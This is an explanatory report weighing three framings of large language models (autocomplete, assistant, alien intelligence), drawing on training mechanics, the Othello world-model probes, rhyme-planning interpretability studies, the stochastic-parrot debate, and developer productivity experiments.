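# Whether large language models are best understood as alien intelligence, as assistants or as autocomplete

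## How language models are made, and three ways of describing them

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a vast amount of text, to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who build software with these models disagree about how to describe them. Some treat a model as a very capable intern. Others call it autocomplete and regard its output as worthless or harmful. A third group describes it as an alien intelligence that can do one task strikingly well and be strikingly unreliable at the next. Engineers rely on their picture of the model when they decide which work to give it and how closely to read what it produces.

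### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of these systems, uses the fragment "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". "Deserved" and "expected" are likely next words; "grapes" is not. With invented numbers, and counting each word as one token, the distribution might look like this:

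| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| deserved | 0.50 |
| expected | 0.30 |
| had | 0.08 |
| grapes | 0.0001 |
| all other words together | 0.1199 |

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over web pages, books and code, and at each position compare its prediction with the token that actually came next. An optimisation program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons, so that the actual token gets a higher probability. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training maximises:

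L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and Θ stands for the weights. If the sentence about the professor continues with "deserved", the model in the table scores log 0.50, or about −0.69. A model that gave the word a probability of 0.05 would score about −3.0. Pretraining pushes these scores towards zero over trillions of tokens.

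To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer version. This is the whole procedure, and the continuation it produces may or may not be an answer. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". According to Shanahan, the user is really asking which words tend to follow that sequence in publicly available text. In this case the likely continuation, "Neil Armstrong", is also the true answer.

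A language model that has been through pretraining only will often continue a question instead of answering it. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small and now very old model of this kind. It continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. Engineers can get more useful responses from such a "base model" by making the prompt look like a conversation. Shanahan describes a hidden preface that introduces a knowledgeable AI agent and shows a couple of answered questions, which makes an answer the most likely continuation of the next question.

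### From predictor to assistant

Developers no longer rely on prefaces alone, but also change the weights again in post-training. Verma's handbook on the subject, *What Broke & Why* (2026), sorts the methods by what each one teaches. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form by training the model to reproduce examples of good responses. Preference tuning teaches taste. In its best-known version, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training of the first. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the model's answers, such as a unit test that generated code either passes or fails.

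A small amount of post-training can have a large effect. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion weights and post-training on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. Even for the largest InstructGPT models, post-training took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

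Training a model against a checker can have large effects. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, without the usual first stage of showing it good responses. The rewards depended only on whether the answer was right and the format correct, not on how the model reached the answer. Türkoğlu reports that accuracy on the 2024 round of a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But this result concerns competition mathematics, and most engineering work has no set of correct answers to check against.

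R1-Zero is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This helps because every token the model produces becomes input for the next one, so it can use partial results it has already written. Prompting alone can produce some of the effect. When researchers included worked examples in the prompt for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, its score on school word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Reasoning takes additional computation. DeepSeek's later model R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on one set of competition questions and solved 61.8% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens of output and solved 24.7%. The two models also differ in other ways, so length can't explain the whole gap. A chain of thought may also contain mistakes, and the answer can be wrong even when the reasoning is convincing.

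An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Van Duijn and colleagues define it as a model plus a "harness", a piece of ordinary code. The model outputs a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, Piper told Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, that a video game she was modifying had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. The agent found the screenshot, read the message and changed the code, and the game then worked.

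So it helps to ask whether a claim is about a model or about a system built around one. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and filters. A model that makes errors when it steps through an algorithm in text may get the right result once the harness lets it run the same algorithm as code. Someone who has tested only the model will underrate what the system can do, and the system's good results may be due largely to the harness.

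### Four facts that any description has to fit

**The weights normally stay fixed after training.** Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer, with nothing carried over between calls. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation because the software sends the earlier turns along with each new message. An agent that works out a difficult request today must therefore work it out again tomorrow, unless someone gives it notes. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) gave agents such notes, in the form of rules distilled from each episode and stored outside the model. Success rates rose as the notes accumulated and stayed flat for the same models without them, so the improvement came from the notes.

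*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes some exceptions, models that update their own weights after release. It also gives a good reason why these are rare, which is that benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one particular set of weights and may no longer hold when the weights change. Developers do release new versions, but the weights usually stay fixed between them.

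The **context window** is a model's working memory, the text it can take into account at one time. Instructions, conversation, files and tool results all have to fit in it. In the standard design, part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples that part. The software around the model cuts or summarises old material to save room, and an instruction that drops out of the window has no further effect on the model.

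**The program samples its output.** With the probabilities in the table, the same prompt yields "deserved" in half of all runs and "expected" in three out of ten. Each token affects all the later ones, so small differences grow. Engineers can make the program take the likeliest token every time, but many systems keep some randomness. A single success therefore doesn't show that a model will succeed reliably. If a model completes a task on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed ten times in a row only about 11% of the time.

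**The same model runs in many copies.** The weights are a file, and a company can run as many copies as it has computers for. A harness may call one model in several roles, once to propose a step and again to evaluate it. Copies can have different contents in their context windows, but they share the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots, so one copy is a weaker check on another than one person is on another person.

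### What a framing is, and how to judge one

An engineer cannot predict from these facts what a model will do on a task nobody has tried yet. People therefore rely on a framing, which describes a system by its likeness to something familiar, and use it to infer behaviour they haven't seen from behaviour they have. Someone who has watched a new colleague write a good database query will trust that colleague with a simpler one without a test. If people think of the model as a colleague, the same inference seems justified without a test.

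One way to judge a framing is to use it to predict how a model will handle a task it hasn't been tried on. The prediction is written down first, and the task is run several times because output is sampled. The results are then compared with that prediction and with predictions based on rival framings. A framing is useful if it leads to predictions that are correct and specific enough that they could have been wrong.

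The comparison of a model to a compiler shows how the test works. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions the same way every time. A programmer who takes the comparison seriously will expect the same prompt to always give the same program, and won't read the output. Both are mistakes, because sampling can produce a different program each time and the code can be faulty. But the comparison also suggests feeding error messages back in until the code runs, which is sound practice. The blog post *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs* discusses a paper that tried out this comparison and two others, the pair programmer and the search engine. Each fitted some situations but not others, so a fair verdict on a framing has to specify which kinds of work it suits.

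Other writers also treat these labels as predictions. The forum post *against llm reductionism* points out that if models learn only shallow patterns, they should do badly on material unlike their training data, which people can test. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, starts from a similar trio of pattern-matcher, alien creature and digital human. It says that which one is right matters because good mental models help people predict and control what an AI system does.

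### The three framings

On the autocomplete framing, a model strings together likely words with no grasp of whether they are true. Critics express this view with the phrase "stochastic parrot." It suggests that a model will do well on subjects its training text covers heavily and badly on others, but sound equally fluent on both. Many who hold this view add that the output is not worth having, or harms the people who must deal with it, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

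People who use the assistant framing compare a model to a quick, well-read junior colleague, the "intern" of many engineers' advice. They predict its behavior from their experience with people, so they expect a model that can do the hard version of a task to manage the easy one, and a clear brief to get better work than a vague one. Piper argues that for almost all tasks on a computer, expecting Claude to do what a very smart and very motivated human would do gives better predictions than any alternative.

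The alien framing holds that language models are intelligent, but in a way unlike humans. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed" and that its intelligence is not directly comparable to ours. If so, human strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to a model's. Success on one task may be weak evidence of success on another that looks similar, a pattern usually called jaggedness, so engineers need to test a model on each kind of work separately.

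Suppose a model has repaired a memory leak in a large C program, and an engineer now wants the same kind of repair in a language that only their company uses. Someone who sees the model as an assistant would expect it to do well, because a programmer who understands leaks can learn a new syntax from the manual. Someone who sees it as autocomplete would expect it to do badly, because the internet is full of repaired C programs but has nothing in the company's language. Someone who sees it as an alien intelligence would make neither prediction, and would suggest trying a dozen repairs and checking them with a test suite to see which prediction is right.

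### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about language models often mix four questions: what kind of mechanism the model is, how well it performs, whether anyone should use its output, and whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model.

Piper criticizes an inference of this kind. Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that models write by making statistical guesses about the next word, and Piper complains that he has since promoted the piece as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. That argument moves from what a model is to how well it performs without measuring performance. The mechanism also needs careful description, because the objective that shaped a system may not describe what the finished system does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution,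 which selected human brains for reproduction, even though nobody doing a sum is thinking about reproduction.

Performance doesn't settle whether a model should be used, either. A mediocre model may be worth using where a wrong answer takes ten seconds to spot, and a school can reasonably keep an excellent one away from homework. People also bring consciousness into the discussion through the words they choose. Shanahan accepts "knows" and "thinks" as harmless shorthand when everyone understands them that way, as when someone says that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, but warns that people easily forget it is shorthand when they talk about language models. Others define "intelligent" as "conscious" and then deny that models are intelligent. Piper replies that anyone whose real argument is about consciousness has no need to bring up token prediction.

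This report is about what a model is, how well it performs and whether to use its output. Whether a model is conscious is a separate question, and the engineer with the leaking program can make and test all those forecasts without answering it.

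## The view that a language model is only autocomplete

People who call a language model autocomplete usually have an argument for it. It starts from how developers make the model and ends with what the model must lack:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. A system does only what its developers trained it to do.
3. Predicting tokens takes no grasp of what the tokens mean.
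4. So a language model has no grasp of what its text means.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the steps. A child can recite a poem without understanding it, but that doesn't prove that every child who recites it fails to understand it. For the conclusion to follow, the third step must be stronger. It must say that however well a system predicts tokens, it learns only patterns in the tokens by doing so. The best defenders of the view argue for this stronger claim.

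### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. One day the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help her, because nothing sent through the cable connected the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks.

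Bender (2026) drew the same conclusion in a university lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*. She argued that a learner with access only to form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language and not the meanings speakers pair with them, learns only patterns in form. The octopus is intelligent by assumption and the supposed problem is the data, so a bigger model or a better training algorithm would not answer the argument.

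Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to the models of the day in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about the costs and harms of ever larger models, but it also gave critics their slogan by defining a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how those forms tend to combine and not by what they mean. Part of their evidence came from experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and showed that models had relied on those clues to score well. They also explain why the output seems meaningful anyway. People make sense of text by imagining someone who meant something by it, even when there was no such person. They deny that generated text rests on "any model of the world", because the training data never included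 sharing thoughts with a listener. Researchers can test this last claim, since it is about what happens inside the network.

Critics still hold this view, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give it a more careful philosophical form in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. On their account, whether she is talking about a flying mammal or sports equipment depends on which she has in mind, even if everyone around her takes it the other way. A model, they argue, has nothing in mind that could determine which is meant. The word "bat" enters it as the same list of numbers in both uses. They add that because developers train models "from start to finish"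 to predict tokens, any beliefs a model has are beliefs about which tokens go together.

The point about "bat" holds only at the input. Each later layer of the network mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the numbers representing "bat" in a report on a cricket match soon differ from those in a guide to caves. The point about intentions is harder to answer. Some philosophers reply that a speaker who has read only a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, by picking up the name from people who use it, and that models pick up words the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person isn't talking about the emperor, so they conclude that a speaker must intend to borrow a word from others for it to keep its reference.

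This dispute has little bearing on engineering, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the output meaningless but accept that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from it. Bender and Inie (2026) hold in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless execution of a task would not make a system intelligent. No performance could count against that view, so it makes no prediction about performance. The octopus story does imply a prediction, that the imitation will break down when a request requires connecting words with things. The claim that a language model has no model of the world also implies a prediction about performance.

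### What training rewards and what a network computes

The argument starts from a true description of the pretrained model, since pretraining rewards only prediction. The claim that a system does only what its developers trained it to do is true of a language model's output, because the model computes probabilities for the next token every time it runs. But the training objective does not support the same claim about the computation behind that output. The pretraining score depends only on the output, so training favours any change to the weights that improves the score, whatever kind of computation results.

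Suppose a web page shows a short program followed by the numbers it printed. A network could guess those numbers from their resemblance to other printed numbers, but it would often be wrong. The reliable method is to step through the program, and the training objective favours this in a network large enough to do some of it. But a simple shortcut that works on most pages also scores well, so nobody can tell from the objective which of the two a network has learned.

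*Large language models have learned to use language*, a 2025 commentary, argues that a general-purpose network can learn language if it has a simple rule for reducing prediction error, the capacity to track long-distance associations, and a body of language use to learn from. It presents this as the success of a research programme that goes back to 1990, and calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. Calling the label an insult does not refute it, but the history matters because it shows that some researchers took prediction seriously as a way of learning language long before there were chatbots to defend.

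The argument also gets later training wrong. Reinforcement learning with a checker raises the expected reward of the model's own answers:

J(Θ) = E[r(x, y)], where y is drawn from P(y | x; Θ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, Θ again stands for the weights, and r is the reward, for example 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to where it started. Unlike the pretraining score, this formula doesn't compare the answer with existing text, so an answer that nobody has ever written earns the full reward if it passes. "From start to finish" is therefore wrong about a model like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved at competition mathematics through rewards of this kind.

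For the milder case of training on human ratings, Shanahan argues that the resulting model is equivalent to one pretrained on a larger corpus, with a lot of extra text of the sort that raters like. It still produces likely words, but from a slightly skewed distribution. That seems fair when raters prefer one familiar kind of reply to another. It is less convincing when the reward comes from a checker, because the imaginary extra text would then have to include correct solutions that no person wrote, and "a model of human text" would no longer be an informative description.

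Agents weaken the inference further. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models work by predicting the next token, but denies that the pretraining objective sets the limits of what a deployed system can do. In an agent, predicting the next token amounts to choosing the next action.

### A network trained on Othello moves

Whether prediction can produce a model of anything beyond the text is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in a game simple enough to check the answer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. The training data contained only lists of moves, written as squares such as C5 or D6, with one token for each of the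 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It included neither the board nor the rules, which puts the network in a position close to that of the octopus on the cable. The network was trained only to predict the next move and was not rewarded for playing well.

For every step of games it had not seen, the researchers checked whether the network's top choice was a legal move:

| Version of the network | Illegal moves |
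|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% |
| Trained on human championship games | 5.17% |
| Trained on 20 million random legal games | 0.01% |
| Trained on 20 million random legal games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |

The last row shows a test for memorization. Othello has four possible opening moves, so leaving out games that open with C5 removes a quarter of all possible games from training. The network still made almost no illegal moves in those games, which it could not have seen.

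Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass along) encode the state of the board. They trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from these activations whether each square is black, white or empty. A probe can succeed only if the activations contain that information. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while a probe of the same type on an untrained network got 26.2% wrong at the same layer.

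But a probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations in mid-computation until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, then let the network finish. A network that uses the board state to choose moves should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Without the alteration, its predictions would have contained 2.68 errors when scored against the same boards. The averages were 0.06 and 2.59 in another 1,000 cases where no legal game can reach the altered board, so memorized games can't explain the network's success there.

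*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy in which a player hears suggestions for their next Othello move, nearly all of them legal, and then finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The probe corresponds to finding the seeds, and the intervention to swapping one seed and hearing the suggestions change.

Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because a linear one, the simplest kind, never got its error rate below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the same network and found that the labels were the problem. A linear probe does well when it labels discs as "the current player's" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white, which makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides in turn.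 Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They also found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tests how a network adapts to new tasks, on the assumption that a network that had learned the board would apply that knowledge to them. By this test, the Othello network relies on heuristics rather than on the state of the board. The paper also cites work that examined the inside of such a network and found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a network can work out the state of each square from many narrow rules and use the result to pick legal moves, yet have little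 that helps with any other task. This matters to engineers because real projects are full of tasks that differ slightly from the training text.

Defenders of the octopus argument can also reply that the moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, and an ordinary program can compute one from the other, so the network needed no contact with anything outside its text. Text about bears and sticks doesn't fully determine the facts about them in this way. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that a system trained only to predict can learn more than which tokens go together. The remaining dispute is about how much of the world can be reconstructed from text about it. A modern model has far more to learn from than the octopus had, since its training text includes hunting manuals, physics textbooks and many stories about bears.

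### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Autocomplete on a phone suggests one word at a time, so calling a language model autocomplete encourages people to think that it has no information about where its sentence is going. Anthropic's researchers expected something like this when they studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. In their example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a rhyme. It could improvise, writing the line token by token and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it.

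The researchers used tools that pick out features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, which is consistent with planning rather than a late choice of rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted at the line break a feature for a word they had chosen, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

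A model can produce one token at a time while its activations already carry information about a word several tokens ahead. It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Results on other models conflict. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts both an early sign of the coming rhyme, found at the end of the first line, and intermediate words that help to reach the rhyme as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for information about the rhyme at the line break and found a clear sign of planning only in the largest models of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families. In the smaller ones, up to 8 billion parameters, the measured effect was indistinguishable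 from zero. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced the computation and found that even larger models begin the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and bring in the rhyme. On this evidence, some models plan some rhymes, so the general claim that a language model only ever looks at the next word is false. Evidence of planning in a couplet does not show that a model has planned a 2,000-line program.

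### Instructions that go against the training text

Researchers can also test the autocomplete view by giving models tasks on which common patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English. The rules combined features that are rare or absent in real languages, and the prompts contained no sample sentences to copy. If models rely only on which words and symbols tend to occur together, their output should keep reverting to ordinary patterns.

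Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 outputs for each model and rule, usually with three different wordings of the instructions. The models included GPT-4o, a Llama model with no post-training, and Qwen with its written reasoning switched on and off. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Some outputs matched a difficult translation key exactly. The researchers call this an existence proof, since one such success is enough to refute the claim that surface patterns explain everything. They conclude only that the claim is false, and say the result is no evidence of understanding like a person's.

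They also point out that if "pattern" can mean a regularity at any level of abstraction, then everything a model does is pattern matching, and so is a lot of what people do. The label is informative only when it means matching shallow patterns, and the experiment counts against the label in that sense.

The parrot comparison is harder to apply to reasoning models. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that people should stop describing these models as mere stochastic parrots because, unlike parrots, they gain information from their own output. Zimmerman and colleagues ran Qwen with and without reasoning because they expected training on written reasoning to change how strongly surface patterns influence the output. But they chose their models to cover a range of types, not to provide a controlled comparison, so their results can't show how much difference reasoning makes.

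### Two open problems in mathematics

An open problem in mathematics is a harder test than an invented grammar of whether a model can only recombine what people have written, because nobody has written the solution. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, for a given number of points in a plane, no arrangement has essentially more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled square grid. The model proved that some arrangements do, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

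An internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026). The conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. It proved the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

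Both results are disproofs, but the figures don't support the idea that models are merely good at trying huge numbers of candidates until one breaks a conjecture. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the forum user djbinder looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

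These proofs refute the forecast that a model must fail wherever its training text contains no answer. They are weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because the correctness of a Lean proof depends only on its form, so a learner that has never encountered a bear could in principle write one. The proofs also don't show what the models computed internally. And a model has to find a disproof only once, with experts or a proof checker ready to examine it, while an engineer usually needs a model to succeed at the same kind of task every time, often with nobody checking.

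### Shanahan's middle position

Shanahan accepts much of the critics' description of the mechanism but not their low opinion of what it can do. On this view, a model does predict the next token, but a surprising number of tasks that demand intelligence in people can be reduced to that. A language model represents an enormously complex distribution over what a whole population writes, and it can complete patterns it has never met. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", it will continue "crick, crack" with "cruck". Cutting and pasting fragments of training text would never solve a reasoning problem that the text doesn't contain. Because the distribution is drawn from many people's writing, Shanahan expects a different sort of intelligence from any one person's, better in some ways and worse in others.

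Shanahan is stricter about when a model can be said to believe something. Someone who believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask a colleague, and change their mind. A bare model can do none of this. It contains the fact as an encyclopedia does, and Shanahan accepts that it "stores" or "encodes" knowledge. Shanahan thinks the word "believes" starts to make sense only for a whole system that can check its statements against something outside itself, and concluded in 2023 that the simple chatbots of the time did not meet this condition. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and revises its code comes closer to meeting it, at least for the code.

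Reasoning is a separate case because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can know this without having seen a squirgle. So a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons. Shanahan worries about whether its reasoning can be trusted. Each step of a theorem prover's computation mirrors a valid step of logic, whereas a model completes a pattern that usually, but not always, produces a valid argument. Shanahan would trust a model's arguments fully only if researchers found a mechanism inside it that follows logic in the same way. The OpenAI results show a way around this problem, because Lean checks the finished proof and mathematicians can rely on it without knowing how the model found it.

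Shanahan overreaches in one claim, that no internal mechanism of a bare model could be sensitive to whether its text is true. In the Othello network, researchers found activations that vary with the actual state of the board and that determine which moves the network predicts. An Othello game is a tiny world, and every fact in it follows from the moves, but Shanahan's claim rules out any such mechanism.

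Shanahan's advice on how to talk about models is close to the critics'. He suggests restating a claim in terms of what the system does when an ordinary word like "knows" might mislead. Bender and Inie suggest asking what a system is "good for" instead of "good at", and naming the input and output. For example, "We use it to turn bug reports into draft patches" gives the use but not how often the patches work, which has to be tested. An engineer can follow this advice without agreeing that the model understands nothing.

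### What survives of the autocomplete view

The experiments contradict the conclusion that a model understands nothing, in the sense that it has only shallow patterns to work with, but two of the predictions people draw from that conclusion still hold.

A model's output leans towards what is common in its training text. Zimmerman and colleagues found that models could follow rules that ran against familiar patterns, but that "generation remains strongly constrained by superficial plausibility". Performance varied between models, and some rules were much harder than others. The researchers used several wordings of most prompts because earlier research had shown that small changes in phrasing can change what a model does. For an engineer, this means that unusual conventions are a risk even when the instructions are in the model's context window. If a company's code uses a familiar function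 name for something unfamiliar, the output will still tend towards the familiar use, and a correct result on one file is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Rewording a request and running it again is a quick way to find out how much the result depends on the phrasing.

Nothing in the prediction of tokens checks whether a statement is true. The same computation produces true sentences and plausible false ones, and both are equally fluent. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* describes this as the part of the parrot comparison that still fits, even for very advanced models. Training with a checker makes correct answers more likely on the kinds of problem the checker covers, but the model is normally deployed without it. A team that wants a checker during use has to build one into the harness, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a person who looks up the source.

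## The view that the output is worthless or harmful

Some people conclude that a language model's output isn't worth the time it takes to check, or that nobody should accept it at all. People who say "stochastic parrot" often mean both this and the autocomplete view, but a person can hold either view without the other.

Jarkko Sakkinen, who writes patches for the Linux kernel, holds something close to the autocomplete view without judging the output worthless or harmful. In a 2026 discussion that Ryabitsev-Prime started on a kernel developers' social network, Sakkinen called even the strongest model "just a fancy non-modifiable database" with a fixed program. In the same post, he predicted real benefits when good developers use models for development and good lawyers use them for law. A programmer could just as consistently accept everything researchers found in the Othello network, agree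 that models understand a good deal, and still reject their code because of the electricity used to produce it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the record of a vote among the developers of a large Linux distribution, includes a proposal of this kind. Its backers did not object to the technology as such, but considered its effect on the climate reason enough to reject it.

People who call the output worthless or harmful may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. Some mean it is too poor to use. Others mean it does harm wherever it is used, because it hides defects, has unclear copyright, takes up reviewers' time or leaves programmers less skilled. Still others would refuse it however good it became. Complaints about quality and reviewers' time usually use the word "slop", which means low-quality machine-generated text or code that someone has passed on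 with little checking. The word therefore describes the sender's conduct as well as the model's output.

### Is the output too poor to use?

Projects that ban model output often give quality as one reason. The council of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, wrote in *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) that popular models are great at producing "plausibly looking, but meaningless content". The backers of a proposed ban at Debian argued that a model can never know whether its output is correct because it only produces likely combinations of its training data. That argument doesn't show how often the output is wrong, but they also made a testable prediction. Because Debian's packaging rules have changed over the years, they expect a model to mix conventions from different periods and invent copyright notices. This fits the tendency of models to drift towards whatever is common in their training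 text, though the proposal doesn't count how often it happens.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested whether such output helps in real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers with years of experience on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, as *Let’s talk about LLMs*, a sceptical essay by a web programmer, points out.

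This is good evidence against trusting programmers' own estimates of how much a model helps them. It is weaker evidence that the output was worthless, even in early 2025, because these developers knew their code so well that a model could add little to their knowledge. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR also learned that many developers were not submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This removes the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR considered the figures unreliable, thought the true speed-up was probably larger, and decided to change the design.

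Faster work is no use if the project then rejects it. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades a model's code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In a comparison Anthropic published the following month, its own model Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a programmer needs T hours to write a change by hand, and r hours to prompt a model and review its attempt. The attempt is acceptable with probability p, and if it fails, the programmer writes the change by hand after all. The expected time with the model is then

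r + (1 − p)T

which is less than T whenever r < pT. If we treat 49.1% as a probability, the model saves time on a two-hour change as long as prompting and review together take less than about 59 minutes. For someone who can judge the code quickly, such output is far from worthless. Someone who accepts it unread will get the bad half along with the good.

*Let’s talk about LLMs* also makes a more careful argument, which would hold even if the code were perfect. It relies on the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued that working out what software must do and how its concepts fit together is harder than writing the code. If coding is a fraction f of the work and a model reduces it to nothing, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling put coding at one-sixth of a software task, which gives a factor of 1.2. A tenfold gain would require coding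 to be nine-tenths of the work.

The arithmetic is right, but even a factor of 1.2 means doing six days' work in five, which most teams would welcome. Models also now help with more than the coding. *An AI Haters Guide to Code with LLMs*, which is scathing about the AI industry, reports that people can get a summary of the problems in a large, old codebase within minutes, and that consultants can give more reliable estimates. It partly agrees with Brooks, holding that human understanding and choice of goals are now the bottleneck. The huge rewrites that agents completed in 2026 are a special case, since the old program already settles most of what the new one must do.

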